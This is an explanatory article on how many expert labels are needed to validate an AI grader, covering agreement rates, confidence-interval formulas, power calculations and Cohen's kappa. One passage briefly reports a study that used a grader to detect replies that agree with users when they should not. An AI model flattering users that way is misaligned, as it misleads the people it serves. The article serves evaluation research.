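# How many expert labels make agreement between an AI grader and human experts credible

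## What a comparison with experts measures

An AI grader, also called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autograder, is a language model that judges a response against written criteria. Developers use graders to score open-ended work that a simple program cannot check, such as research reports, medical summaries or long coding sessions. They usually trust a grader because it agreed with human experts on a small set of responses. How much this agreement proves depends on how many judgements the experts made and what the developer wants to conclude from it.

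Many graders work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a response. The grader receives one criterion and one case (a prompt with one response to it), and returns a judgement of met or not met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example of a wrong judgement. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a configuration file. The assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal such keys and never to mention this rule. It refuses, but cites the rule by name. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The correct answer was no, but the grader answered yes on the ground that the assistant had kept the key secret.

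Even the best models that Peng and colleagues tested, on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, made mistakes like this often enough to matter. The top scores were 94.7 out of 100 on research reports and 89.4 on coding sessions; guessing would score 50. Such errors can also spread to other models through training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of training in which a weighted scoring rule turns a grader's verdicts on single criteria into the reward, so the model in training learns from the wrong verdicts too. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accordingly recommends calibrating graders closely against human experts.

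But experts are expensive and slow. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts needed more than an hour on average to compare the deliverables for one task. Oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, according to *Metric Match* (2026), by Unell, Boneh and colleagues. At that rate and an hour per label, 100 labels would cost $50,000. Checking a single criterion is quicker. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 person-hours on their 2,458 labels, or 12 minutes each, including a second independent label and the settling of disagreements. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues put the cost of their best AI grading method at less than a thousandth of that of even non-expert human graders. One of the expert-graded sets in that report, on specialised biology, has 48 items.

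According to Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, teams commonly have experts rate a convenient sample, compute an agreement figure, and let the grader do all further work alone if the figure clears a chosen threshold. Kim adds that teams do not typically justify the size of the sample.

### One hundred judgements

Suppose a team draws 100 cases at random, each with one criterion, and has both an expert and its AI grader judge them. These cases, with both verdicts, are the team's expert-labelled set. The numbers are invented but typical.

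| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of judgements on which the two verdicts match, here (72 + 14) / 100 = 86%. It is the most commonly published figure, and it combines two different abilities. Sensitivity is the share of judgements the experts marked met that the grader also marks met, here 72/80 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of judgements the experts marked not met that the grader also marks not met, here 14/20 = 0.70. The grader therefore wrongly fails 10% of the responses the experts passed and wrongly passes 30% of those they failed.

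The weak specificity hardly shows in the 86%, because met judgements outnumber the others four to one: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86. On cases of which the expert passed only half, a grader with exactly the same two error rates would agree 80% of the time. And a useless grader that marked everything met would reach 80% agreement on the original 100. For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against choosing graders by raw agreement, and recommend Youden's J or its equivalent on a scale from 0 to 1, balanced accuracy:

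J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60

J is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A grader that marks every criterion as met has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is also 0. If one model truly meets the criteria 10 percentage points more often than another, a grader with a J of 0.60 will on average report a gap of 6 points. This holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models.

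Kappa takes another route to the same worry. It starts from the agreement that the two pass rates would produce if the verdicts were otherwise unrelated. The expert marks 80% of the judgements met and the grader 78%, so both would say "met" by chance in 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624 of cases, and both "not met" in 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.668. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the grader actually covers:

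kappa = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.192 / 0.332 = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, though kappa can be much lower when one of the two verdicts is rare. Unlike kappa, sensitivity and specificity treat the expert as correct. This is a simplification, because a second expert might agree with the grader in some of the 14 cases where the first expert did not.

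### From the sample to the population

These figures all describe 100 judgements that already have an expert's verdict, but the team needs to know how the grader will do on the thousands that will never get one. Unell and colleagues formally distinguish the true reliability over the full collection of cases from the estimate based on the subset that humans labelled.

A grader's agreement rate on a sample can differ by chance from its rate in the population. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) points out that a grader that agrees with humans on 30 out of 30 items has only been shown to align with them on that sample. A grader with a 95% agreement rate in the population would agree on all 30 items about one time in five, and one with a 90% rate would do so about one time in 25.

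A worse problem arises when the labelled cases come from a different population than future ones, because more labels of the same kind do not help. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) kept the graders fixed and varied the coding agents they judged, using 35 public submissions on 250 software issues. Test results served as the reference. The more capable the agent, the more often the graders accepted patches that failed the tests. A team that validated its grader on an older model's output would have missed those errors.

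A confidence interval accounts only for chance in sampling. It is a range around the sample figure, calculated by a method that captures the population value in a stated share of repeated samples, normally 95%. For 86 agreements in 100, the interval runs from about 78% to about 91%. Its half-width, the distance from the middle to either end, is just under 7 points. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, reports 96.2% agreement with a much narrower interval, from 94.7% to 97.6%. Figures for part of a sample have wider intervals than figures for the whole because they are based on fewer judgements. The specificity of 0.70 is based on 20 judgements and its interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so the team knows rather little about how often its grader passes bad work.

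Power, which is assessed before a study takes place, is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose the team will conclude that agreement exceeds 80% only if the whole interval lies above 80%. With 100 labels, it then needs at least 88 agreements. The chance of getting them is only about one in three if the grader's population rate is 86%, and rises to about 80% if the rate is 90%. With a power of one third, the study will probably fail to show that agreement exceeds 80% even though it does, and the team may then discard an adequate grader.

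### Four claims in one sentence

"The grader agrees with experts" can mean at least four different claims, which require different numbers of labels and, in one case, a different kind of label.

Taken literally, the sentence means that agreement in the population is above some threshold. Unell and colleagues are concerned with this when they ask whether a grader is reliable enough to deploy. The number of labels needed depends mostly on how far the true agreement rate is from the threshold. The 100 judgements in the example are enough to show that agreement is above 75%, but not that it is above 80%, even though the observed rate was 86%.

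Teams often want to claim that their grader is as good as another expert. To judge that claim from 86% agreement, one also needs to know how often two experts agree. In *MKA*, the human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time because the criteria were factual checks, so a grader at 86% would have been a poor substitute. In *GDPval*, experts had to choose the better of two pieces of work and agreed on only 71% of comparisons, while the automated grader agreed with them on 66%. The running example has only one expert verdict per case, so it cannot support this claim, however many cases the team adds.

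*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a formal procedure for deciding when a model may replace a human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended it to data in which different people label different items. The extended test replaces one human label per item with the grader's and checks, under a rule fixed in advance, whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse". With the default prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of grader and dataset. About 100 items were often enough, but each needs at least three human labels, for a total of at least 300.

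A third use of the sentence is to support an average score. When the grader's results show that a model meets 78% of the criteria, readers take that figure to be right. Individual mistakes don't distort the average if they cancel out. In the example, the 8 wrong fails and 6 wrong passes nearly cancel, so the grader's 78% is close to the expert's 80%, but this is mostly due to the example's pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity. Its expected score is 0.6 times the true rate plus 0.3, which is correct only when the true rate is 75%. A model that truly meets half the criteria would score 60%, and one that meets 95% would score 87%.

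Errors do more damage when they all go in the same direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used a grader to detect replies that agree with the user when they should not. Of 299 replies, the grader caught all 131 that most human annotators had flagged, and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168. Its agreement with the annotators was 92%, higher than in the running example, but its labels gave a rate of 52% for such replies, compared with 44% from the annotators' labels.

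A grader can also rank work well and still get the average mark wrong. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven graders' marks for student projects, out of 100, with those of teaching assistants. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but marked on average 41 points too low. The smaller Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, 0.46, and the smallest bias, about 6 points. The graders used a slightly modified rubric and had no report of the code being run, which may explain part of the gap between their marks and the assistants'. A similar problem can arise when researchers compare two averages. In Arawjo's simulations, even with a kappa of 0.81, tests on raw grader scores could find a difference that did not exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

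Correcting an average also requires expert labels. For a grader with the example's error rates and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels, half of them on responses that humans judged correct, to bring the full width of the interval below 10 percentage points.

Finally, a team that has rewritten its rubric or moved to a newer model may only want to know that the changed grader is no worse than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a new model can score higher or lower overall, rank the responses differently or fail to tell them apart, and that one change can occur without the others. It recommends testing the new grader on a fixed set of cases from the same domain before it scores anything that counts. If both graders judge the same labelled cases, only the cases where their verdicts differ help show which one agrees better with the expert. Suppose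 the new version agrees with the expert on 84 of the 100 cases, two fewer than before. It may have changed two verdicts, both for the worse, or it may have lost 12 agreements and gained 10. The second pattern is much noisier, so the true loss could be far larger than in the first.

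## Error bars and sample sizes for an agreement rate

Many published agreement figures come without a confidence interval. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) searched a psychology database for articles that reported the accuracy of language models and found that fewer than half gave a confidence interval or a standard error. There is little excuse for omitting the interval from a plain agreement rate, because the calculation takes one line.

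The interval of 78% to 91% for the running example comes from one of several formulas, all of which treat the 100 judgements as independent draws with the same chance of agreement. Several labels on the same case aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formulas give. A team also can't measure agreement on the same labels it used to adjust the grader's prompt, so Arawjo advises researchers to tune the grader on separate data.

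### Four formulas

Let x be the number of agreements, n the number of labels and p = x/n the observed rate. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The textbook formula, known as the Wald interval, is

p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample rate and the population rate. In the example it is 0.0347, and the interval runs from 79% to 93%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed.

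This approximation is poor when n is small or the rate is close to 100%. Sample rates then cluster near the 100% limit, so a symmetrical interval has the wrong shape. The formula also calculates the standard error from the sample rate, so a sample with unusually high agreement gives both a rate that is too high and an interval that is too short. At 30 agreements out of 30, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) points out that this makes no sense for a finite sample. Slightly lower rates give intervals that extend past 100%. This happens at rates between 84% and 100% with 20 labels, and between 96% and 100% with 100 labels.

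The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For every possible population rate, it takes the standard error that would apply if that rate were the true one, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. This leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

(x + z²/2 ± z √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 86 agreements in 100, this is (87.92 ± 7.07) / 103.84, or 77.9% to 91.5%. Since z² is close to 4, the midpoint is roughly the agreement rate after adding two agreements and two disagreements to the data. As a shortcut, the Agresti–Coull interval adds these four observations and then applies the Wald formula, which gives 78% to 92% here.

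The Clopper–Pearson interval works directly with binomial probabilities and needs no normal approximation. Its lower limit is the population rate at which 86 or more agreements would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 86 or fewer would. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies, the limits are

B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

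The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that all population rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, and updates this with the data. The result (the posterior) is a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, and its middle 95% runs from

B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1)

Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the population rate lies in this range. People often read an ordinary 95% confidence interval this way too, but its 95% refers to the share of repeated samples whose intervals would contain the population rate. A common variant, the Jeffreys interval, adds one half to each count instead of one.

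| Method | 86 of 100 | 14 of 20 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 79% to 93% | 50% to 90% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78% to 91% | 48% to 85% | 89% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 78% to 92% | 46% to 88% | 88% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 78% to 91% | 48% to 85% | 89% to 100% |

### How often each interval contains the true rate

The usual test of an interval method is its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the population value. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and they calculated several kinds of interval for each of the 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

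Intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates, also fell short. If a sample has 30 agreements out of 30, every resample will too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Wilson and beta-posterior intervals came close to their nominal coverage at all four sample sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals never fall below nominal coverage, but they are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and advise against the CLT below a few hundred items.

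Anthropic had published the opposite advice a few months earlier. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended CLT standard errors, with a 95% interval extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and considered the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. The first recommendation in Anthropic's summary of that paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), is "Use the Central Limit Theorem". Both sides accept the CLT for large samples. Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions, which the summary puts at hundreds or thousands, although one of Miller's examples has only 164. Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of items. They give no exact cut-off, because how large a sample must be depends on the case and is hard to determine beforehand. Their better argument is that the alternatives are just as easy to apply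 and do no worse on large samples.

The choice of interval matters more at some true agreement rates than at others. The 92.5% figure doesn't show this because it averages over all rates from 0 to 1, but the coverage at a particular rate can be calculated from the binomial distribution. With 100 labels and a true rate of 86%, the Wald interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time, which is hardly a problem. If the true rate is 95%, coverage drops to 88% with 100 labels and 64% with 20. The 20-label figure is so low mainly because more than a third of such samples contain no disagreements, which shrinks the interval to a single point at 100%. At the same true rate of 95%, the Wilson interval's coverage is 97% with 100 labels and 92% with 20.

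Other simulations fit this pattern. Engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, well below the ceiling, and found that simple bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy 95% to 96% of the time with 100, 200 or 400 inputs. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) used a sample size of 20, the same as for the specificity in the running example, and reported coverage averaged over all rates of 85.1% for Wald intervals and 95.3% for Wilson intervals.

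Wilson intervals can also miss the true rate too often. With 11 labels and a true rate of 95%, they contain it only 90% of the time. Intervals from the beta posterior depend on a starting assumption about the true rate. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true rates clustered around 83%, intervals that assumed all rates equally likely were too wide, though the problem faded as the data grew. Either method is adequate for 100 expert labels. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites earlier comparisons that recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes Wilson as a frequent choice for general use. Clopper–Pearson makes sense if a regulator or customer demands guaranteed coverage.

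### The rarer verdict sets the number of labels

To plan a study, a team can turn the Wald formula round and solve it for n. If h is the desired half-width,

n = z² p(1 − p) / h²

The Wald formula's faults matter little here, because at 86% agreement the Wilson interval has almost the same width. Halving the interval's half-width requires four times as many labels. At 86% agreement, a half-width of 10 percentage points requires about 46 labels, and a half-width of 5 points requires about 185.

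A margin of error in percentage points can be misleading when disagreement is rare. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* argues for setting the margin relative to the proportion being estimated. If a grader disagrees with experts on 2% of judgements, a margin of 5 points is useless because it is more than twice the disagreement rate. A margin of 1 point, half the disagreement rate, requires about 750 labels.

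For sensitivity, n is the number of items the experts marked positive, and for specificity it is the number they marked negative. Anglin illustrates this with a set of 2,000 texts. Human coders found the concept of interest in 300 of them. If a model identifies 88% of those 300, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 91%, and the other 1,700 texts don't narrow it. If the coders had found the concept in only 30 texts, the interval around 88% would run from 72% to 96%.

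In the running example, sensitivity is estimated from 80 judgements and has an interval of 81% to 95%. Specificity is estimated from only 20 judgements, and its interval is more than twice as wide.

The shortage of failed responses also makes Youden's J imprecise. J is the grader's pass rate on responses the expert passed minus its pass rate on those the expert failed, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and about 90% of its variance comes from the 20 failed responses. Because J is a difference between two independent proportions, a team can calculate its interval with methods for such differences. One of these, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as better than the CLT but harder to implement, combines the Wilson limits of the two rates and gives about 0.37 to 0.76. A true gap of 10 points between two models could therefore be reported as 4 to 8 points, instead of the 6 calculated earlier.

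The table shows what different levels of precision take, if experts fail 20% of randomly drawn responses as in the example.

| Half-width | Labels for 86% agreement | Expert-failed responses for 70% specificity | Random cases that contain them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 46 | 81 | 405 |
| 5 points | 185 | 323 | 1,615 |
| 3 points | 514 | 896 | 4,480 |

A team that wants both figures to within 5 points needs nearly nine times as many labels as it would for the agreement rate alone. At the 12 minutes per label that Peng and colleagues spent, labeling 1,615 cases would take 323 hours.

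For teams that don't want to treat the expert as correct whenever the two verdicts differ, Anglin suggests percent positive and percent negative agreement. Negative agreement is twice the number of judgements that both raters marked not met, divided by the total number of not-met verdicts they gave. In the example that is 28 / (20 + 22) = 0.67. The same calculation for met verdicts gives a positive agreement of 144 / (80 + 78) = 0.91. Neither is a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply.

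Positive agreement is identical to the F1 score, a common accuracy measure in machine learning. Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian method for putting error bars on that score. The method adds one to each of the four cells of the table, draws many plausible sets of population shares from the resulting distribution, and calculates the score for each set. Its coverage stayed close to the nominal level, while the bootstrap's fell short. For negative agreement in the running example, it gives a range of about 0.48 to 0.79. Anglin proposes a bootstrap that includes a few invented observations in each cell, so that a sample with no errors can no longer produce an interval of zero width.

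### Beating a threshold

A team that wants to show that agreement exceeds 80% needs a different calculation, in which p₀ is the threshold and p₁ is the true rate. The team will declare success if the sample rate reaches a cutoff, which has to meet two conditions.

If the true rate is only p₀, the grader should pass no more than 5% of the time. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean, so the bar must be at least

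p₀ + 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If the true rate is p₁, the grader should pass at least 80% of the time, which is the power of the study. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.842 standard errors below the mean. The bar can therefore be no higher than

p₁ − 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

The smallest adequate sample is the one at which these two limits meet:

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

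For a threshold of 80% and a true rate of 86%, this is ((0.658 + 0.292) / 0.06)², or about 250 labels, of which at least 211 would need to be agreements. The number of labels falls to about 83 if the true rate is 90% and about 32 if it is 95%, but rises to about 1,050 if it is 83%. Miller derives a sample size for comparing two models in the same way. In his example, which assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference between their scores on a question, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions.

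The team in the running example got 86 agreements on its 100 labels, one short of the 87 it needed to pass this test. A grader whose true rate is 86% reaches 87 only about 46% of the time. The rule used earlier, that the whole two-sided 95% interval must lie above 80%, is stricter. It allows a false pass only 2.5% of the time, so the formula uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, and the required number of labels rises to about 320 for a true rate of 86% and about 110 for a true rate of 90%.

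The calculation depends on p₁, which nobody knows in advance. A pilot study is a poor guide to it, because the first 100 labels are compatible with any true rate from 78%, at which the grader should fail, to 91%, at which 100 labels would have been more than enough. The team would do better to set p₁ to the lowest agreement rate at which it would still want to accept the grader. If that is 86%, the team should budget for 250 labels. With 100 labels, the 5% test reaches 80% power only for graders with a true rate of about 89% or more. The team should also fix the number of labels beforehand, because if it keeps adding labels and stops as soon as the grader passes the test, a bad grader will pass more than 5% of the time.

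Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels per condition, but that advice is for correcting averages with a few labels. Thirty labels are weak evidence of agreement. If the grader agreed with the experts on 26 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate would run from 70% to 95%.

### No disagreements at all

Suppose the grader agrees with the expert on every label. If its true disagreement rate is d, the chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at the 5% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

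d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 60 labels without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 5%. After 30 it could be 10%, and the team needs 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The rule gives a one-sided limit, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval in the table above leaves 2.5% at each end, so its limit for 30 agreements is slightly looser, at 12% disagreement.

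The rule applies to each verdict separately. If the grader in the running example had failed all 20 responses that the expert failed, it could still pass up to 14% of bad responses.

Planning a study around zero disagreements is risky. A grader that disagrees with experts on 1% of judgements will match all 60 expert labels only 55% of the time, and one that disagrees on 2% will do so 30% of the time. A single disagreement in 60 raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. If the team plans for 93 labels and allows one disagreement, it can still conclude that the disagreement rate is no higher than 5%, and the grader with 1% disagreement will pass 76% of the time.

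### Finding enough examples of a rare verdict

Some criteria are almost always met. Suppose experts find that 6% of responses break a safety rule. A random sample of 100 cases will contain about six violations. If the grader catches four of them, the interval for its specificity (the share of violations it catches) runs from 30% to 90%.

If the grader caught 35 of 50 violations, the interval would be 56% to 81%. A sample of 833 cases (50 / 0.06) would contain 50 violations on average, but nearly half of such samples would contain fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 50, the team has to draw about 1,030 cases, which on average contain 62 violations with a standard deviation of just under 8. At 12 minutes per case, the experts would work for 206 hours and spend more than 90% of that time on responses that follow the rule. Teams can reduce this time by deliberately looking for likely violations,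 but the labelled cases then no longer represent the population, so the agreement rate needs a correction.

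## Kappa and its error bars

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to discount the agreement that a grader can reach without reading the responses. In the running example, a grader that marked everything as met would have a kappa of 0, and the team's grader has a kappa of 0.58.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The grader and the expert disagree on 14% of the judgements, but given their pass rates, they would disagree on 33.2% by chance. The actual disagreement is 42% of the chance disagreement, so kappa is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

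### Two standard errors

If the team knew the chance agreement exactly, kappa would just be the agreement rate on a different scale. With pₒ for the agreement rate and pₑ for chance agreement, its standard error would be

SE = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

In the example this is 0.0347 / 0.332 = 0.105. Dividing by 0.332 makes the error bars three times as long as those of the agreement rate.

But the team estimates chance agreement from the same 100 judgements, so it varies from sample to sample too. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, pointed out that the simple formula contradicts itself, because it holds both raters' pass rates fixed while it lets the individual cells of the table vary. Their own formula fixes only the number of cases. The manual for a widely used statistics package, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, writes it in three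 parts:

SE = √((A + B − C)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

- A covers the agreements. For each verdict, take the share of judgements on which both raters gave it, and multiply by [1 − (r + c)(1 − κ)]². Here r and c are the expert's and the grader's overall rates of giving that verdict. Add the two results.
- B covers the disagreements. For each kind, take its share of the judgements and multiply by the square of a sum: the grader's overall rate for the verdict the expert gave, plus the expert's overall rate for the verdict the grader gave. Add the two results and multiply by (1 − κ)².
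- C is [κ − pₑ(1 − κ)]².

For the running example, A + B − C = 0.175 + 0.025 − 0.088 = 0.112, and the standard error is 0.101. The 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.38 to 0.78, and the simple formula gives almost the same interval, 0.37 to 0.78.

The two formulas can differ more than this. In an example with 200 cases and three categories, Fleiss and colleagues calculated a variance of 0.002885, while the simple formula gave 0.003810. A team that planned with the simple formula would therefore collect about a third more labels than it needed. The simple formula overstated the variance in the many numerical examples they studied, so it is a cautious choice for rough planning, but there's no reason to use it after the data have been collected.

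To shrink kappa's half-width to 0.10, the team would need about 390 labels by the fuller formula or 420 by the simple one. At 12 minutes per label, that is about 80 hours of expert time. For the agreement rate, 46 labels are enough to get a half-width of 10 percentage points.

### Landis and Koch's grades

Many studies describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The running example's 0.58 is moderate, but its interval runs from fair to substantial. Even with 400 labels, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.68, which includes both moderate and substantial values.

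Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such scales. They argue that the right standard depends on the use, so 0.70 might be good enough for a runner's heart-rate monitor but not for a medical decision. Researchers also apply the grades to coefficients Landis and Koch never intended them for, and the grades don't account for sampling error.

A recent validation of an AI tool shows how uncertain a grade such as "fair" agreement can be. In *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial system that reads dental scans with an experienced orthodontist on 59 patients. They checked their sample size with the simple formula, which gave a half-width of 0.20 with about 56 patients for one measure, the overlap of the front teeth. Kappa for this measure was 0.32, which they described as fair agreement. With a half-width of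 about 0.19, the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.51, or from slight to moderate agreement.

### The same grader can have a kappa of 0.80 or 0.43

Kappa also depends on the share of responses that the expert marks met. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, so that it misjudges one response in ten whatever the expert's verdict. Its agreement rate is then 90% and its Youden's J is 0.80 at every share. The table shows how its kappa changes with that share.

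| Expert marks met | Kappa | Grader's "not met" verdicts that are right | Labels for a half-width of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 90% | 140 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 69% | 260 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 50% | 500 |
| 95% | 0.43 | 32% | 775 |

In the last row, the expert marks 95% of the judgements as met and the grader marks 86%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.824, so with observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots similar curves for two equally accurate raters, and the decline in kappa becomes evident once the more common verdict makes up over 60% of cases.

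Feinstein and Cicchetti made this objection famous in their 1990 paper "High agreement but low kappa". *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 X-rays. Kappa is 0.63 if they see the disease progressing in 37% of the X-rays, but lower if they see it in 80%, even though they agree equally often.

In extreme cases, kappa can be negative even when two raters agree on almost every response. Suppose the expert fails two responses out of 100 and the grader fails two different ones. They agree on 96% of the judgements, but kappa is −0.02. All 96 agreements are on responses that both raters passed, so the sample contains no evidence that the grader can recognise a failure.

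That is the main reply to the objection. The table's third column shows what the falling kappa reflects. When half the responses are bad, nine out of ten of the grader's "not met" verdicts are right. When only 5% are bad, the grader correctly fails 4.5 responses in every 100 on average but also fails 9.5 good ones, so about two out of three of its "not met" verdicts are wrong. The grader is much less useful for finding bad responses in the second case, even though its error rates are the same. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that kappa's problems are exaggerated, partly because any reasonable measure has to depend on how common each verdict is.

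Kappa equals J when the grader and the expert have the same pass rate, which is why the two are so close in the running example (0.58 and 0.60). If 95% of the expert labels are "met", a grader with a matching pass rate would need a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81 to reach a kappa of 0.80. It could pass about a fifth of the bad responses but fail only one in a hundred of the good ones.

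However, a team can't tell from a low kappa on a skewed set whether the grader is poor or the criterion is just easy to meet. Ranking criteria by kappa is also misleading, because those that nearly every response meets will tend to come last, even if the grader's error rates are the same on all of them.

When one verdict is rare, a single response can also change kappa substantially. In the case with 96% agreement, replacing one good response with a bad one that both raters fail leaves agreement at 96% but raises kappa from −0.02 to 0.31.

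Critics' second complaint is about how kappa treats raters with different pass rates. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, at the same agreement rate, raters with similar pass rates get a lower kappa than raters with different ones. Suppose the grader in the running example still made 14 errors, but all of them were good responses that it failed. Its pass rate would drop to 66%, compared with the expert's 80%, and kappa would rise from 0.58 to 0.65. The higher value is defensible, since this grader would catch every bad response. But its average score would be 14 points too low, so a team that wants to report averages can't choose between graders by kappa alone.

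### Alternatives to kappa

Several other coefficients avoid a low value when one verdict is rare. They differ mostly in what they count as chance.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that raters who guess are equally likely to choose either of two labels, so chance agreement is always 0.5. PABAK therefore equals 2pₒ − 1, which is the observed agreement rate pₒ on another scale, and it has the same weakness as that rate.

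Gwet (2008) proposed the coefficient AC1, which has since become popular in medical research. It assumes that raters are certain about some cases and guess with even odds on the others, and it estimates how often they guess from how evenly they use the two verdicts. If m is the average of the two pass rates, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2m(1 − m) and then applies kappa's formula. Vach and Gerke object that 2m(1 − m) is the probability that two independent raters with this pass rate would *disagree*. In the running example, AC1's chance agreement is 0.332, the same as the chance disagreement in the kappa calculation (1 − 0.668). Because 2m(1 − m) shrinks as one verdict becomes rarer, AC1 rises even if agreement stays the same.

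Macro-F1 is the plain average of positive and negative agreement, which are 0.91 and 0.67 in the running example. It gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one. J also weights them equally, but it treats the expert as correct.

The next table compares these coefficients for three graders. The first is the grader in the running example, and the second marks all 100 of the same responses as met. The third is the grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity, in the case where the expert passes 95% of the responses.

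| | Running example | Marks everything met | 90% accurate, 95% met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0 | 0.43 |
| PABAK | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |

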